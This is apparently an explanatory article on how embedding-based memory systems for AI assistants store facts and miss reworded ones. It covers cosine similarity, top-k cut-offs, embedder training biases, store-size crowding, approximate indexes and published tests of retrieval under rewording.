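# When embedding search misses a reworded fact: how AI memory systems fail silently, and how to test and repair them

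## How a memory system stores a fact and finds it again

A language model carries nothing over from one conversation to the next, because it works from the text in its prompt and each new conversation starts with a new prompt. To remember people or past tasks, an assistant or agent needs a memory system, which is software that stores facts from earlier conversations or tasks outside the language model and supplies some of them when a new question comes. *HEAMS* (Goel, Lavoie and colleagues, 2026) lists ChatGPT, Claude and the open-source agents OpenClaw and Hermes as examples of assistants and agents with memory.

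A memory system gives the model only some of its stored facts because a regular user soon accumulates so much text that resending it all with every question would be too expensive. *Memory for Autonomous LLM Agents* (Du, 2026) also points out that models recall details less reliably from the middle of a long prompt. To choose which facts to supply, the system usually turns the question and each stored fact into a list of numbers, then takes the few facts whose numbers are closest to the question's. This works most of the time, but a fact worded very differently from the question can rank too low to be included, and the assistant then answers without it and gives no sign that anything is missing.

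### From conversation to store

To store a conversation, developers either save its text in short pieces or have a language model read it and write out the facts worth keeping. Yuan, Su and Yao (2026) built both versions for an experiment in *Diagnosing Retrieval vs. Utilization Bottlenecks in LLM Agent Memory*. The raw version stored the conversation three turns at a time, with speaker names and timestamps, and needed no language model. The extracting version sent each session to GPT-5-mini with an instruction to list every fact as a statement that makes sense on its own, and the prompt included the example "Alice adopted a golden retriever named Max in March". A second call compared each new fact with similar ones already stored to determine whether to add it, update an old entry or do nothing.

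Either way the result is a collection of short texts. Each entry is a memory, usually a sentence or a short passage.

Next an embedder, a model trained for this one job, turns each memory into a vector, which is a fixed-length list of numbers. The embedder in that experiment, text-embedding-3-small, produces 1,536 numbers for a text of any length. The individual numbers have no readable meaning, but training pushes texts with similar meanings towards similar vectors. The closeness of two vectors can therefore serve as an estimate of how close two texts are in meaning, though the estimate is imperfect and rewording makes it less reliable.

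The system stores each vector with its text in an index, a data structure for finding nearby vectors quickly. With a few thousand memories, a computer can compare the question with every one. Larger stores generally use approximate methods such as HNSW, which searches by following links between nearby vectors. These methods have a small risk of missing a memory that a full comparison would have found.

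### From question to answer

When the user asks something, the same embedder turns the question into a vector too. (It has to be the same one, since vectors from different embedders are not comparable.) The system then scores the memories by their closeness to the question, most often with cosine similarity. For a question vector q and a memory vector m, each with n numbers:

cos(q, m) = (q₁m₁ + q₂m₂ + … + qₙmₙ) / (‖q‖ × ‖m‖)

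Here ‖q‖ is the length of q, the square root of q₁² + q₂² + … + qₙ², and ‖m‖ is the same for m. The similarity ranges from −1 to 1 and depends only on the angle between the vectors. It is 1 when they point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles. For example, if q = (3, 4) and m = (4, 3), the numerator is 3×4 + 4×3 = 24 and both lengths are 5, so the similarity is 24/25 = 0.96. If m is (4, −3) instead, the numerator is 12 − 12 = 0, so the similarity is 0.

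Yuan and colleagues describe cosine similarity as the default in most deployed memory systems. Memory Bank, a managed memory service, sorts by straight-line (Euclidean) distance instead, according to Google Cloud's *Fetch memories* documentation. Many embedders produce vectors of length 1, for which the squared distance equals 2 − 2cos(q, m), so both measures put the memories in the same order.

The system passes on the k best-ranked memories, called the top-k, and drops the rest. The value of k is usually small. Memory Bank returns 3 memories by default, and Yuan and colleagues used 5. Wu, Lin and colleagues (2026) used 10 when they reimplemented twelve memory methods for comparison in *Memory in the LLM Era*. The default is also 10 in the *Search Memories* documentation for Mem0, a commercial memory product. These figures count entries, and five session summaries can hold more text than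 ten one-sentence facts. You can picture the top-k as the memories in a region around the question's vector, called its neighbourhood. Memories outside that region are not available for answering the question.

Some systems add a similarity cut-off, a minimum score that a memory must reach whatever its rank. Mem0 sets it at 0.1 by default, which removes very little, while Supermemory, another memory product, sets it at 0.6. The two settings can't be compared directly, because embedders differ in how they spread their scores. According to Cloudflare's *Result controls* documentation, a higher cut-off leaves only close matches, while a lower one finds more of the right memories but may let in more of the wrong ones. Systems can also raise the scores of recent and important memories, a pattern that *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) presents as the most common.

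In the last step, the system pastes the text of the chosen memories into a prompt with the question, and a language model, called the answer model, writes the reply from that prompt. The answer model never sees the rest of the store. Yuan and colleagues told GPT-5-mini to answer briefly from the memories and, if they didn't contain enough information, to say so but still try its best. The benchmark paper *Keep It InMind* (2026) emphasizes that the search must determine which memories are relevant before the system consults the language model, the only component with knowledge of the world.

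The method described so far is dense retrieval, which finds stored texts whose vectors are close to the question's. Lexical search, an older method, finds texts that share words with the question. Its usual scoring formula, BM25, raises a memory's score for each word of the question it contains, and by far more for rare words than for common ones. Each repetition of a word adds a little less, and a long memory needs more matches than a short one to reach the same score. Wu and colleagues rate lexical search highly for names and exact phrases. It fails when the memory uses other words for the same thing. Hybrid search runs both methods and merges their rankings.

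In 2026, dense retrieval is the usual choice. *A Survey of Agent Memory in the Second Half* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) calls the vector database the "dominant implementation" of external memory. Of the 12 methods that Wu and colleagues catalogued, 11 use vector search, and four of those also use lexical search. Mem0's current version is hybrid. *MemoryTax* (2026) tests an alternative design in which coding agents keep the raw history and search it with their own tools.

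### Six memories and one question

Suppose a user once said, "Cashews put me in hospital, so I never touch them," and months later asks, "Do I have any food allergies?" The cashew sentence is the target memory, the stored entry that holds the fact needed for a correct answer. Here are six memories from this user's store, ranked by similarity to the question. The scores are invented for illustration.

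| Rank | Memory | Similarity (invented) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | "I get hay fever every spring." | 0.58 |
| 2 | "My nephew is allergic to eggs." | 0.55 |
| 3 | "I like spicy food, the hotter the better." | 0.47 |
| 4 | "I'm trying to eat less red meat." | 0.43 |
| 5 | "Cashews put me in hospital, so I never touch them." | 0.41 |
| 6 | "My flight to Lisbon leaves on 3 May." | 0.08 |

The first four are competing memories, meaning that they lack the needed fact but rank above the target. They probably rank higher because each is explicitly about allergies or eating. The cashew sentence mentions neither, and to connect it with the question you have to know that a cashew is a food and that a food that puts someone in hospital has probably set off an allergy.

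At k = 3, the answer model receives the memories about hay fever, the nephew and spicy food. A natural reply would be that the user has hay fever but no food allergy on record. At k = 5, it also receives the cashew sentence, but a real store may hold hundreds of remarks about meals and ailments, so five places may not be enough. A cut-off cannot help retrieve the cashew sentence, because it only removes memories. A cut-off of 0.45 removes the cashew sentence even at k = 5, and a cut-off of 0.6 removes every memory.

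Lexical search does no better on this question. The question shares only the word "I" with the cashew sentence, and "I" adds almost nothing to the score because it occurs in most of the store. The spicy-food remark ranks first because it contains "food". If the user had asked "Can I eat cashews?", lexical search would have found the right sentence easily because "cashews" is a rare word.

### Where a fact can go missing

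The cashew sentence at k = 3 is an example of a retrieval miss, in which the target memory is in the store but does not reach the answer model. Any of three other faults would give the user the same wrong reply.

The system may never have stored the fact, because the extracting model treated the cashew remark as small talk. Or it may have stored the fact and later erased it. In *What Happens Inside Agent Memory?* (Mao, Zhao and colleagues, 2026), the smallest Qwen-3 model, with 0.6 billion parameters, overwrote a fact about a car with an unrelated one about liking hiking, while the 8-billion-parameter version kept the fact about the car.

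The system may have lost part of the fact when storing it. "User doesn't eat cashews" is accurate, but it no longer mentions the hospital, so it reads like a matter of taste. *MemFail* (Garg, Song and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of "I am deathly allergic to peanuts" being shortened to "allergic to peanuts".

Retrieval can also work while the answer model fails to use the retrieved text. The prompt may contain the cashew sentence, but the model overlooks it because it doesn't include the word "allergy".

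Garg and colleagues classify these faults by asking four questions in order. Is some trace of the fact in the store? Did its critical details survive? Was it in the top-k? Did the answer model use it? The first "no" determines the type of fault, so a retrieval miss means the fact was stored with its critical details intact but was not in the top-k.

Other researchers classify failures differently, which affects how to read their figures. Yuan and colleagues count as "retrieval failure" both a memory that the search did not find and one stored without enough detail, so their totals include storage failures. He, Zhoubian and colleagues (2026) separate the two in *Memory Tax*, which is a different paper from *MemoryTax*. They tested eleven memory systems in October 2026, with Qwen3-Embedding-0.6B as the embedder and answer models ranging from Qwen3.5-4B to GPT-5.6 Luna.

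He and colleagues traced a sample of facts into the stores and found that MemoryOS had kept 98.4% of them intact, while Memory-R2 had kept 72.6% intact and stored nothing for 6.6%. Search cannot recover facts lost in storage. MAGMA and LightMem scored nearly as well when given the right memories directly as when given the original conversation turns, and far better than when they had to find those memories themselves. Their stores therefore held most of what they needed, but much of it was not reaching the answer model. One cause He and colleagues noticed was that memory systems can reword facts during extraction, making the stored wording less similar to the user's later question.

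### Why a miss gives no sign

Nearest-neighbour search returns the k nearest vectors however far away they are. A library catalogue shows an empty page when it lacks a title, but this kind of search still returns results when nothing stored matches the query. Microsoft warns users of its vector search that a query returns k results whenever the index holds at least k documents, even if some are a poor match. A similarity cut-off can reduce the number of results, but competing memories on the same topic will often clear it.

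Deleting the cashew sentence from the example store and asking the question again at k = 3 returns the same three memories with the same scores, so the prompt is identical. The answer model therefore cannot distinguish a user with no food allergy from one who has been hospitalized because of one. A better model would not help, since the difference is not in its input. At best, the model can reply that it has no record of a food allergy, which is consistent with the prompt but wrong when the store contains the cashew sentence.

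Nothing looks wrong from outside, either. Mao and colleagues call failures in these pipelines "silent by construction", because every stage produces well-formed output and the final answer is fluent. The search call succeeded and returned the usual number of results. The only evidence is that the target memory ranked fifth, and nobody will notice that without already knowing which memory the question needed.

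## Why a reworded fact can rank below irrelevant ones

The cashew sentence ranked fifth because its similarity to the question was modest and four other memories scored higher. Anything that lowers the target memory's score or adds higher-scoring memories can therefore cause a miss. An index can also cause a miss by skipping the target memory without scoring it.

### What training teaches an embedder

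Developers train most embedders with a contrastive loss, a number that shrinks as a question's vector moves closer to the right text than to a group of wrong ones. The usual version is InfoNCE. For a question q and its right text d⁺:

loss = −ln [ exp(cos(q, d⁺)/τ) / Σ exp(cos(q, d)/τ) ]

The sum covers d⁺ and all the wrong texts, which are usually the right texts for other questions in the same training batch. The temperature, τ, is a constant that sets how much small differences in similarity matter. Suppose τ is 0.1, the right text has a similarity of 0.6, and two wrong texts have 0.5 and 0.2. The three exponentials are about 403, 148 and 7, so the fraction is 403/559 = 0.72 and the loss is 0.33. If training raises the right text's similarity to 0.7, the loss falls to 0.13. The wrong text at 0.5 adds about twenty times as much to the sum as the one at 0.2, so training pushes hardest against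 the wrong texts most similar to the question.

The formula uses only the developers' choices of which texts belong together, and has no term for meaning or truth. An embedder handles new sentences well when they resemble pairs from its training, which is why dense retrieval can handle much ordinary rewording. But probably no training step ever paired "Do I have any food allergies?" with a remark about cashews and a hospital, so how close their embeddings are depends on what the embedder learned from other pairs.

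The choice of training pairs makes a large difference. In *Collapse of Dense Retrievers*, Fayyaz, Modarressi and colleagues (2025) tested two versions of an embedder called Contriever on questions from Google users, with 2.7 million passages to search. The first, trained without labelled questions on matching pairs taken from the same document, put the right passage in the top 10 for 41% of questions. The second had further training on MS MARCO, a collection of web search questions with passages marked as relevant, and reached 71%.

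Training on paraphrases does not solve the problem either, because a question is not a paraphrase of its answer. In *Choosing a Text Embedding Model*, Baidya (2026) found that two embedders trained for sentence similarity, LaBSE and mMPNet, scored competitively on similarity tests but did much worse at retrieval than embedders trained for it. Baidya judged the training objective more important than model size.

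Many recent embedders are built from language models, but they may not keep the knowledge that links cashews to allergies. *Fact or Facsimile?* (Wu, Zeng and Ding, 2025) compared nine embedders and three rerankers (models that rescore a shortlist) with the language models they were built from. Each test item had an opening sentence and four continuations, three of which each contained one factual error. The language models usually scored 60–70% when choosing the most probable continuation. The embedders chose the continuation with the most similar vector and mostly scored 25–35%, where guessing would give 25%.

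Wu, Zeng and Ding attribute the loss to contrastive training. Their comparison cannot quite establish that, because the two kinds of model made their choices by different methods and one wrong word may barely change the vector of a whole sentence. Either way, the similarity score a memory system uses does not reliably reflect knowledge in the underlying language model.

### Surface features can outweigh the answer

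Fayyaz and colleagues also measured which features of a text affect its score. They took Wikipedia passages in which annotators had marked facts, such as where a person studied, and used a template to turn each fact into a question. For each feature, they built 250 pairs of texts that differed in that feature and compared the scores. The six main embedders they tested, including Contriever and Dragon+, date from 2021 to 2023.

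All six embedders gave higher scores to a text that used the same form of a name as the question. For "When was Seyhun born?", a passage beginning "Seyhun" scored higher than the same passage beginning "Houshang Seyhoun". Scores were also higher when the sentence with the answer came first rather than later, and when it stood alone rather than being followed by other sentences. Repeating the name raised scores too, but by less. Including the answer raised most of the embedders' scores, but often by less than these surface features did. The version of Contriever trained without labelled questions even scored passages lower on average when they contained the answer.

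Length and position matter because an embedder compresses a whole text into one vector. Some embedders average the vectors of all the words, while others use the vector of a single summary token. Either way, unrelated sentences dilute the relevant one. Fayyaz and colleagues broke similarity scores down by word and found that matching names contributed more than the words of the answer. They also reviewed 60 retrieval errors by hand and assigned one or more likely causes to each. Long documents were a likely cause in 33 errors and literal matching in 11.

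These proportions will differ between memory systems. In a store of one-sentence facts, length and position vary little, so wording should matter more. A store that keeps raw conversation in three-turn chunks is closer to the Wikipedia setting, since the cashew remark may appear in the middle of a chat about restaurants.

Fayyaz and colleagues then combined the effects. One text, the foil, repeated the name from the question twice and added a sentence that mentioned it without giving the answer. The other text contained the answer in the middle of eight unrelated sentences. For a question about who published the game *Assassin's Creed Unity*, the foil mentioned the game's mixed reviews, and the other text named Ubisoft between descriptions of a town in Nigeria. The six embedders scored the text with the answer higher in 0.4% to 2.4% of cases. ReasonIR-8B, a larger embedder from 2025, did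 so in 8.0%, and ColBERT, which keeps a vector for every word, in 7.6%. Few real memories would match this extreme arrangement, so the figures show how strongly surface features can affect ranking, but not how often they push an answer below an irrelevant text in practice.

To test the effect on answers, Fayyaz and colleagues gave the texts to the 2024 models GPT-4o mini and GPT-4o. With the text that held the answer, the models were right 88.0% and 93.6% of the time. With the foil, they were slightly less accurate than with no document. The paper's best-known figure, a 34% drop compared with no document, comes from a third condition in which a false answer was planted in the foil, which does more harm than an ordinary miss.

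Having a language model reword the question before the search reduces these biases. In *Masking or Mitigating?*, Goyal, Mukherjee and colleagues tested five such methods on six retrievers. The best, a simple rewrite, cut the biases by 54% overall but failed when several biases acted together.

The most direct tests of rewording compare a paraphrase with a text that keeps the words but changes the meaning. Blair, Procaccia and Tambe (2026) did this in *Embeddings for Preferences, Not Semantics* with 875 statements of opinion from online deliberation projects. For each statement, GPT-4o wrote one variant that gave the same opinion in different words and one that gave the opposite opinion in nearly the same words. One original said that something should be legal and that religion has no place in politics. The reversed variant, which changed "legal" to "illegal" and "no place" to "a place", scored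 0.87 for similarity to the original, while a rewording that kept the opinion scored 0.82.

Blair and colleagues explain the result by splitting the vector space into a part that carries the opinion and a part that carries everything else, such as topic, style and wording. If the two parts are at right angles, the lead of the reworded text over the reversed one is a sum:

cos(a, reworded) − cos(a, reversed) = Δ(opinion) + Δ(wording)

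In the example, the total is 0.82 − 0.87 = −0.05. Only this total is measured, but the opinion part might favour the rewording by 0.10 while the wording part counts against it by 0.15, which would rank it lower. Cosine similarity gives the two parts equal weight. This does little harm on ordinary data, because people who agree also tend to use similar words.

This test used opinions. *Do General NLP Embeddings Capture Ontological Reasoning?* (Babaei Giglou, D'Souza and Auer, 2026) reports a similar one on factual statements, with 17,796 test items drawn from formal classifications in biology, engineering and other fields. A typical false statement is that an online gaming account is a kind of agent, when it is a kind of online account. The table shows how often each embedder scored the true rewording above the false statement that kept the same words. Random choice would give 50%.

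| Test | Embedder | Broader set | Hard cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opinions | sentence-T5-XL | 65.2% | 48.3% |
| Opinions | e5-large-v2 | 60.4% | 26.7% |
| Opinions | BGE-large-en-v1.5 | 59.2% | 6.3% |
| Opinions | all-mpnet-base-v2 | 57.8% | 8.2% |
| Facts | Qwen3-Embedding-0.6B | 73.9% | 57.2% |
| Facts | Qwen3-Embedding-8B | 73.6% | 56.4% |
| Facts | text-embedding-3-small | 44.2% | 20.1% |
| Facts | text-embedding-3-large | 38.8% | 15.5% |

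For opinions, the broader set is people's real votes on each other's statements, and the hard cases are GPT-4o's variants. For facts, the broader set is the whole test, and the hard cases are the items whose false statement shares almost all its words with the original. The 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 embedder did no better than the 0.6-billion-parameter one, and OpenAI's larger embedder did worse than its smaller one. Yuan and colleagues used one of these embedders, text-embedding-3-small, in their memory experiments, and He and colleagues used another, Qwen3-Embedding-0.6B.

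Results also depend on how much the paraphrase's wording differs from the original. *Sentence Smith* (Li, Michail and colleagues, 2025) tested 29 embedders with paraphrases and with false statements made by editing a sentence's meaning in a controlled way, such as by adding a negation or swapping who did what to whom. One set of paraphrases shared most of its words with the originals (an average word similarity of 0.9), and the other shared far fewer (0.4). On a combined score with a maximum of 1, bge-base-en-v1.5 fell from 0.95 on the first set to 0.69 on the second, and all-MiniLM-L12-v2 fell from 0.92 to 0.56.

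Across all the embedders, the false statement scored at least as high as the paraphrase in 31% of cases when Li and colleagues had replaced a word with its opposite, 29% when they had added a negation, 21% when they had swapped roles, and only 9% when they had replaced a word with a more general one. Errors were rarer than in the opinion test, even for all-mpnet-base-v2, which was in both tests. An embedder's error rate on reworded facts depends on the kind of rewording and the kind of statement the reworded fact competes against.

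These experiments all compare statements with statements, but users of a memory system ask questions. The next section covers direct measurements of the recall lost when testers reword the questions.

### The same score can win in a small store and lose in a large one

The similarity between a question and a memory depends on those two texts alone. The memory's rank depends on the rest of the store as well:

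rank of target = 1 + number of other memories with a higher similarity to the question

A retrieval miss occurs when the target fact's rank is greater than k, the number of memories the system retrieves. If nobody deletes or edits any memories, adding more can worsen the target's rank but never improve it.

Suppose the similarities between the allergy question and a user's other memories follow a bell curve with a mean of 0.20 and a standard deviation of 0.10. The cashew sentence, at 0.41, then scores higher than about 98.2% of them. The other 1.8% rank above it, which is less than one memory in a store of 50 but about 89 in a store of 5,000.

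| Memories in store | Expected number above 0.41 | Expected rank of target | Similarity needed for a place in the top 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0.9 | about 2 | about 0.29 |
| 500 | 8.9 | about 10 | about 0.41 |
| 5,000 | 89 | about 90 | about 0.49 |

The numbers are invented, but the pattern does not depend on them. At k = 10, a target in a store of 50 is still retrieved if 18% of the other memories rank above it, but in a store of 5,000 the limit is 0.18%. A team that tests its system on a new account with a few dozen memories may therefore see no misses, and the same questions may fail a year later with the same embedder and wording.

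The effect of adding texts depends on their topics as well as their number. Wu, Zeng and Ding tested SFR-Embedding-Mistral, the best embedder in their comparison, with 1,000 candidates per question instead of four. Its accuracy fell by only a fifth, from 33.3% to 26.6%, because the 996 extra candidates came from other questions, so most were off topic and easy to reject.

Memories about one person are harder to tell apart. *Beyond RAG for Agent Memory* (Hu, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent's memory as a stream of overlapping events in which many passages are near-duplicates. People return to the same subjects, and each mention adds another entry. If the user in the example mentions hay fever twenty times between March and July, the store holds twenty memories with a similarity of about 0.58 instead of one. The cashew sentence drops from fifth to 24th, and at k = 10 the answer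 model receives ten versions of the fact that the user has hay fever.

Hu and colleagues measured this kind of waste on LoCoMo, a benchmark of long conversations, with text-embedding-3-small as the embedder and Qwen3-8B as the answer model. Plain top-k search over pieces of the conversation needed 10.8 pieces on average to cover all the important words of the correct answer. Their system, xMemory, which separates the conversation into distinct facts and avoids choosing several similar ones, needed 5.7. The gap is consistent with crowding, but xMemory's entries are also written differently, which may account for some of it. LoCoMo conversations run to about 300 turns, which is short compared with years of daily use.

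### Rewriting at storage can remove the matching word

A system that extracts facts rewords what the user said before storing it. Suppose a user says, "We took the Kangoo to Brittany and the clutch went." The extracting model might store "User had car trouble on a trip to France." Months later the user asks, "What went wrong with the Kangoo?" Lexical search would have found the original sentence because it shares the rare word "Kangoo" with the question. The stored sentence shares only the general idea of a fault, so other memories about cars and repairs may well score higher.

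Weller, Boratko and colleagues (2025), in *On the Theoretical Limitations of Embedding-Based Retrieval*, ran an experiment that isolates this effect, though they designed it for another purpose. They had 46 short texts listing things a person likes, and questions asking who likes a particular thing. They then replaced the liked things in the texts with synonyms, such as "spectacles" for "glasses", and left the questions unchanged. BM25, a lexical method, lost more than 89% of its score, while Qwen3 Embedding, a dense method, lost 38.9%. Dense retrieval is therefore much less sensitive to a changed word than lexical search is, but a single substitution in the stored text can still lower its score considerably.

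In a harsher test, Wu, Zeng and Ding had GPT-4.1 reword only the correct continuation, keeping its meaning but making it as unlike the opening sentence as possible. SFR-Embedding-Mistral then got right only about 30% of the questions it had previously answered correctly. The wrong continuations kept their original wording, much as a competing memory might keep a word that the target has lost. But a model extracting memories does not deliberately make its output dissimilar. The embedder had also been right on only a third of the questions before the rewording, probably often by margins so narrow that any change of wording could overturn them.

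Repeated rewriting loses more detail. Some systems summarise their memories and later summarise the summaries, and Hu and colleagues observe that this tends to keep the background that memories share and blur the details that set them apart. Two entries about visits to Lisbon, one with a lost suitcase and one with a broken ankle, could end up as "User often travels to Lisbon." A question about the ankle then has little to match. Under Garg and colleagues' classification, this is no longer a retrieval miss, because the detail is gone from the store. The Kangoo entry is an intermediate case, since it has lost the car's name and the clutch but keeps enough to be useful if the search finds it.

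Rewriting can also help. If the extracting model had stored the cashew remark as "User has a severe cashew allergy", that sentence would be closer to the question than the user's own words were. The section on storage repairs explains how to get this benefit without the losses.

### The limit on combinations of memories

The main subject of Weller and colleagues is a limit that has nothing to do with wording. A vector with d numbers can separate only so many combinations of stored texts. Suppose a store has n memories with vectors of length 1, and we want every possible set of k memories to be the top-k for some question. Suppose also that each memory in the set must beat each memory outside it by a margin of at least 2γ. Then:

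C(n, k) ≤ (1 + 1/γ)^d, and so d ≥ ln C(n, k) / ln(1 + 1/γ)

Here C(n, k) is the number of different sets of k that one can choose from n memories. The proof takes three steps.

1. Take two different sets, S and T, with the question vectors that retrieve them. Some memory i is only in S and some memory j is only in T. The first question must score i above j by at least 2γ, and the second must score j above i by at least 2γ.
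2. Both can hold only if the two question vectors are at least 2γ apart. Every set therefore needs a question vector of its own, well separated from the others.
3. Draw a ball of radius γ around each question vector. The balls do not overlap, and all of them fit inside one ball of radius 1 + γ. Volume grows with the d-th power of the radius, so there is room for at most ((1 + γ)/γ)^d of them.

With γ = 0.1, which Weller and colleagues consider roughly typical, retrieving any set of 10 from 10,000 memories requires at least 33 dimensions, and any set of 100 requires at least 233. Both are far below the 1,536 dimensions of text-embedding-3-small. The minimum also falls as the margin shrinks. A γ of 0.1 means a similarity gap of 0.2, but the cashew sentence missed fourth place by 0.02. At that gap, the minimum for sets of 10 falls from 33 dimensions to 17.

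The bound is a minimum, and real requirements are higher. Weller and colleagues estimated them by adjusting the vectors directly to fit the correct answers, without any text or embedder. They increased the number of stored items until the method could no longer retrieve every possible pair. Extrapolating from small cases, they estimated that this happens at about 500,000 items for 512 dimensions and 4 million for 1,024, far more than a personal memory store holds.

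Real embedders, however, fail much earlier. Weller and colleagues built a dataset called LIMIT, with 50,000 short descriptions of people and 1,000 questions of the form "Who likes X?". Each question has two correct descriptions, both from the same group of 46 people, and almost every possible pair in that group is the answer to some question. Embedders with between 1,024 and 4,096 dimensions, including Qwen3 Embedding, Gemini Embedding and E5-Mistral, struggled to place even 20% of the correct descriptions in the top 100. In a version with only the 46 descriptions, the best embedder had a recall at 2 below 60%, while Gemini 2.5 Pro, given all 46 at once, answered every question correctly.

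Vectors of 12 dimensions can in principle handle the 46-person version, so the theorem alone does not explain why embedders with thousands of dimensions fail it. Weller and colleagues take this as a sign of other weaknesses in the embedders. Unfamiliar material does not seem to be the reason, since training one embedder on similar questions raised its recall at 10 only from almost nothing to 2.8%, whereas training it on the test questions themselves let it memorize most of the answers.

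This fault is different from a miss caused by paraphrase. The questions in LIMIT use the same words as the descriptions, and BM25 came close to a perfect score, so rewording the descriptions would not help. The theorem is also a poor fit for the cashew question, because that question has only one target memory and a great many possible top 10s include it. The limit matters more for questions that need several unrelated memories, such as which friends like both climbing and jazz. If dense retrieval misses a memory that uses the question's own rare words, paraphrase is not the cause, and adding lexical search is a sensible first thing to try.

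### An approximate index can skip the right memory

An approximate index can also miss a reworded fact because it does not compare the question with every memory. An HNSW index, for example, links nearby vectors in layers. A search begins in the sparse top layer, follows links towards vectors closer to the question, and continues in the denser layers below. It can end in a group of fairly close vectors that have no link to the closest one.

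Baidya describes two other common techniques. An IVF index sorts the vectors into clusters and searches only those nearest to the question, so it misses a memory that lies just inside a cluster it did not search. Product quantization compresses each vector into a short code, which makes the similarity scores slightly wrong and can swap the ranks of memories with nearly equal scores.

A direct check is to run the same question vectors against the same stored vectors, uncompressed, with exact search. For each question, count the overlap:

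index recall at k = (exact top-k memories that the approximate index also returned) / k

If exact search returns five memories and the index returns four of them, index recall at 5 is 80%. Average recall over many questions can be high even when the index misses an important memory, so a tester who knows the target memory should look for it in both the exact and approximate results. If it appears in the exact top-k but not the approximate top-k, the index caused the miss. Searching more clusters, or following more links in an HNSW index, will usually recover it but slows the search.

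Exact search takes little computation for one person's memories. Comparing a question with 5,000 memories of 1,536 numbers each takes about 7.7 million multiplications, which an ordinary computer finishes in a few milliseconds. Baidya puts the practical limit for exact search at a few tens of thousands of documents, so a system that keeps a separate store for each user may not need an approximate index. If the target is also missing from the exact top-k, changing the index settings will not retrieve it.

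## Testing a memory store with reworded questions

To measure how often a store misses reworded facts, a tester needs questions whose target memories are already known. Several research groups ran such tests in 2025 and 2026, mostly on document collections. Their results range from a 40% loss to a small gain, so a tester needs to understand why they differ before relying on any one figure.

### What the published tests found

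The test closest to personal memory is in *User as Engram* (Li, 2026). Li stored 100 short facts about a user, such as a favourite spice, and asked for them in two ways. When the prompt repeated the opening of the stored fact ("My favorite spice is"), nearest-neighbour search was almost perfect. On 64 reworded prompts (such as "I love the spice"), four for each of 16 facts, the systems that relied on search scored 60% to 75%. The embedder was all-MiniLM-L6-v2, a small model several years old, and the search returned the top 3 facts.

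The 60–75% scores reflect both the search's recall and the answer model's performance. Li gave the retrieved facts to Mini-Engram-d12, a language model with only 339 million parameters, and counted an answer as right if its first token (a word or piece of a word) was right. Some of the failures therefore came from the answer model. When Li substituted larger models, the scores of the search-based systems shifted, although the search had not changed. The true rate of retrieval misses was probably below the 25–40% that the scores suggest.

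Li's own method scored 96.9% on the reworded prompts without searching. It writes each fact into a table inside the language model, and the model uses the last few words of the prompt to look up a row, so a prompt that ends differently reaches a different row. In a smaller trial, with facts written under one wording, the model answered 10 of 20 prompts, and four of those 10 used the stored wording. Li then wrote a row for every expected wording, which produced the 96.9%, so that score does not show how the method would handle a wording Li had not anticipated. The method also needs a language model trained with such a table, and Li had to train four because no public ones existed.

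In *Out of Style*, Cao, Bhandari and colleagues (2025) tested reworded questions on a much larger scale, using 5,000 questions from each of four question-answering collections for each type of rewriting. GPT-4o mini made the questions less formal, harder to read or more polite. Software added typos or translated the questions into Afrikaans and back. The embedders were Contriever and ModernBERT Embed, and a passage counted as correct if it contained the answer. Averaged over both embedders and all four collections, recall at 5 fell by 19.6% after translation into Afrikaans and back, by 18.5% with typos and by 6.5% with added politeness.

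The largest relative loss was 40.4%, for Contriever on informal versions of MS MARCO web-search questions. ModernBERT Embed had a relative loss of 15.6% on the same questions. Contriever's recall at 5 started at only 25%, so it fell by about ten percentage points, to about 15%. By comparison, Li's systems fell 25 to 40 points from near-perfect scores.

Two studies from April 2026 cover newer embedders built from language models. In *On the Robustness of LLM-Based Dense Retrievers*, Li, Eustratiadis and colleagues (2026) tested six of these and two older designs using nDCG@10, which gives more credit when the right texts rank higher in the top 10. On MS MARCO, replacing one word of the question with a synonym lowered the score by 22–27%, and a machine-written paraphrase lowered it by 13–20%. On HotpotQA, which has longer questions, paraphrasing lowered it by only about 3%. *Lost in Decoding?*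 (2026) reports a similar loss from synonyms, 16–22% for recent dense retrievers.

The other April study, *Are LLM-Based Retrievers Worth Their Cost?* (Abdallah, Holdcroft and colleagues, 2026), used BRIGHT, a set of 1,398 questions that take some reasoning to match to the right document. It concluded that swapping in synonyms or inserting stray words into the question does more harm than paraphrasing it. That conclusion depends heavily on one of the four embedders, ReasonIR, whose score fell 22.4% with synonyms and 17.8% with stray words. E5-Mistral's score fell about 6% with stray words, BGE's fell 1–2% whatever the change, and GTE-Qwen2 scored about 5% higher with synonyms than without.

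### Why the losses differ so much

A changed word matters more in a short question. MS MARCO questions average 6 words and HotpotQA questions 17.6, and Li, Eustratiadis and colleagues suggest that this partly explains why paraphrasing hurt retrieval on MS MARCO but had little effect on HotpotQA. The BRIGHT questions are longer still, averaging from about 90 to about 800 tokens depending on the subject, which may help explain why one to three synonyms had little effect on most embedders. Cao and colleagues found no link between a loss and the number of words that a rewrite added or removed, but this is compatible with an effect of the original question's length. People tend to ask a memory system short questions, such as the six-word "Do I have any food allergies?", so the MS MARCO results are the better guide.

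The quality of the rewording matters too. One automatic synonym swap in the tests by Li, Eustratiadis and colleagues turned a question about when an iPhone "come out" into one about its "arriving out", which nobody would type, so part of the measured loss from synonyms may come from broken English. Machine rewrites can also be too easy. Jang, Sundriyal and colleagues (2026), in *How You Ask Matters! Adaptive RAG Robustness to Query Variations*, had 12 people write two new versions of each of 600 questions. With Contriever as the embedder and Llama-3.1-8B as the answer model, one system answered 37.6% of a set of multi-step questions correctly in the original wording, 23.0% with spelling errors and 17.9% in people's own rewrites. The human rewrites lowered accuracy more than spelling errors did in three of the four systems tested with Contriever. These scores measure answers, and the answer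 model decided when to search, so they don't isolate retrieval. They do suggest that a test built only from machine rewrites will overstate how well a system handles rewording.

A test should reword only the questions, because in a memory system the user's wording changes while the stored text stays the same. *Small Learned Projections for Semantic-Reversal-Aware Retrieval with Spectral Acceleration* (2026) describes a test on 194 legal cases, using an embedder with a small trained layer on top. When the researchers reworded the questions and the stored passages in the same way, the right passage was in the top 10 for 98.5% of cases, compared with 79.4% when they reworded only the questions. The rewordings were deliberately mild, with an average similarity of 0.99 to the originals.

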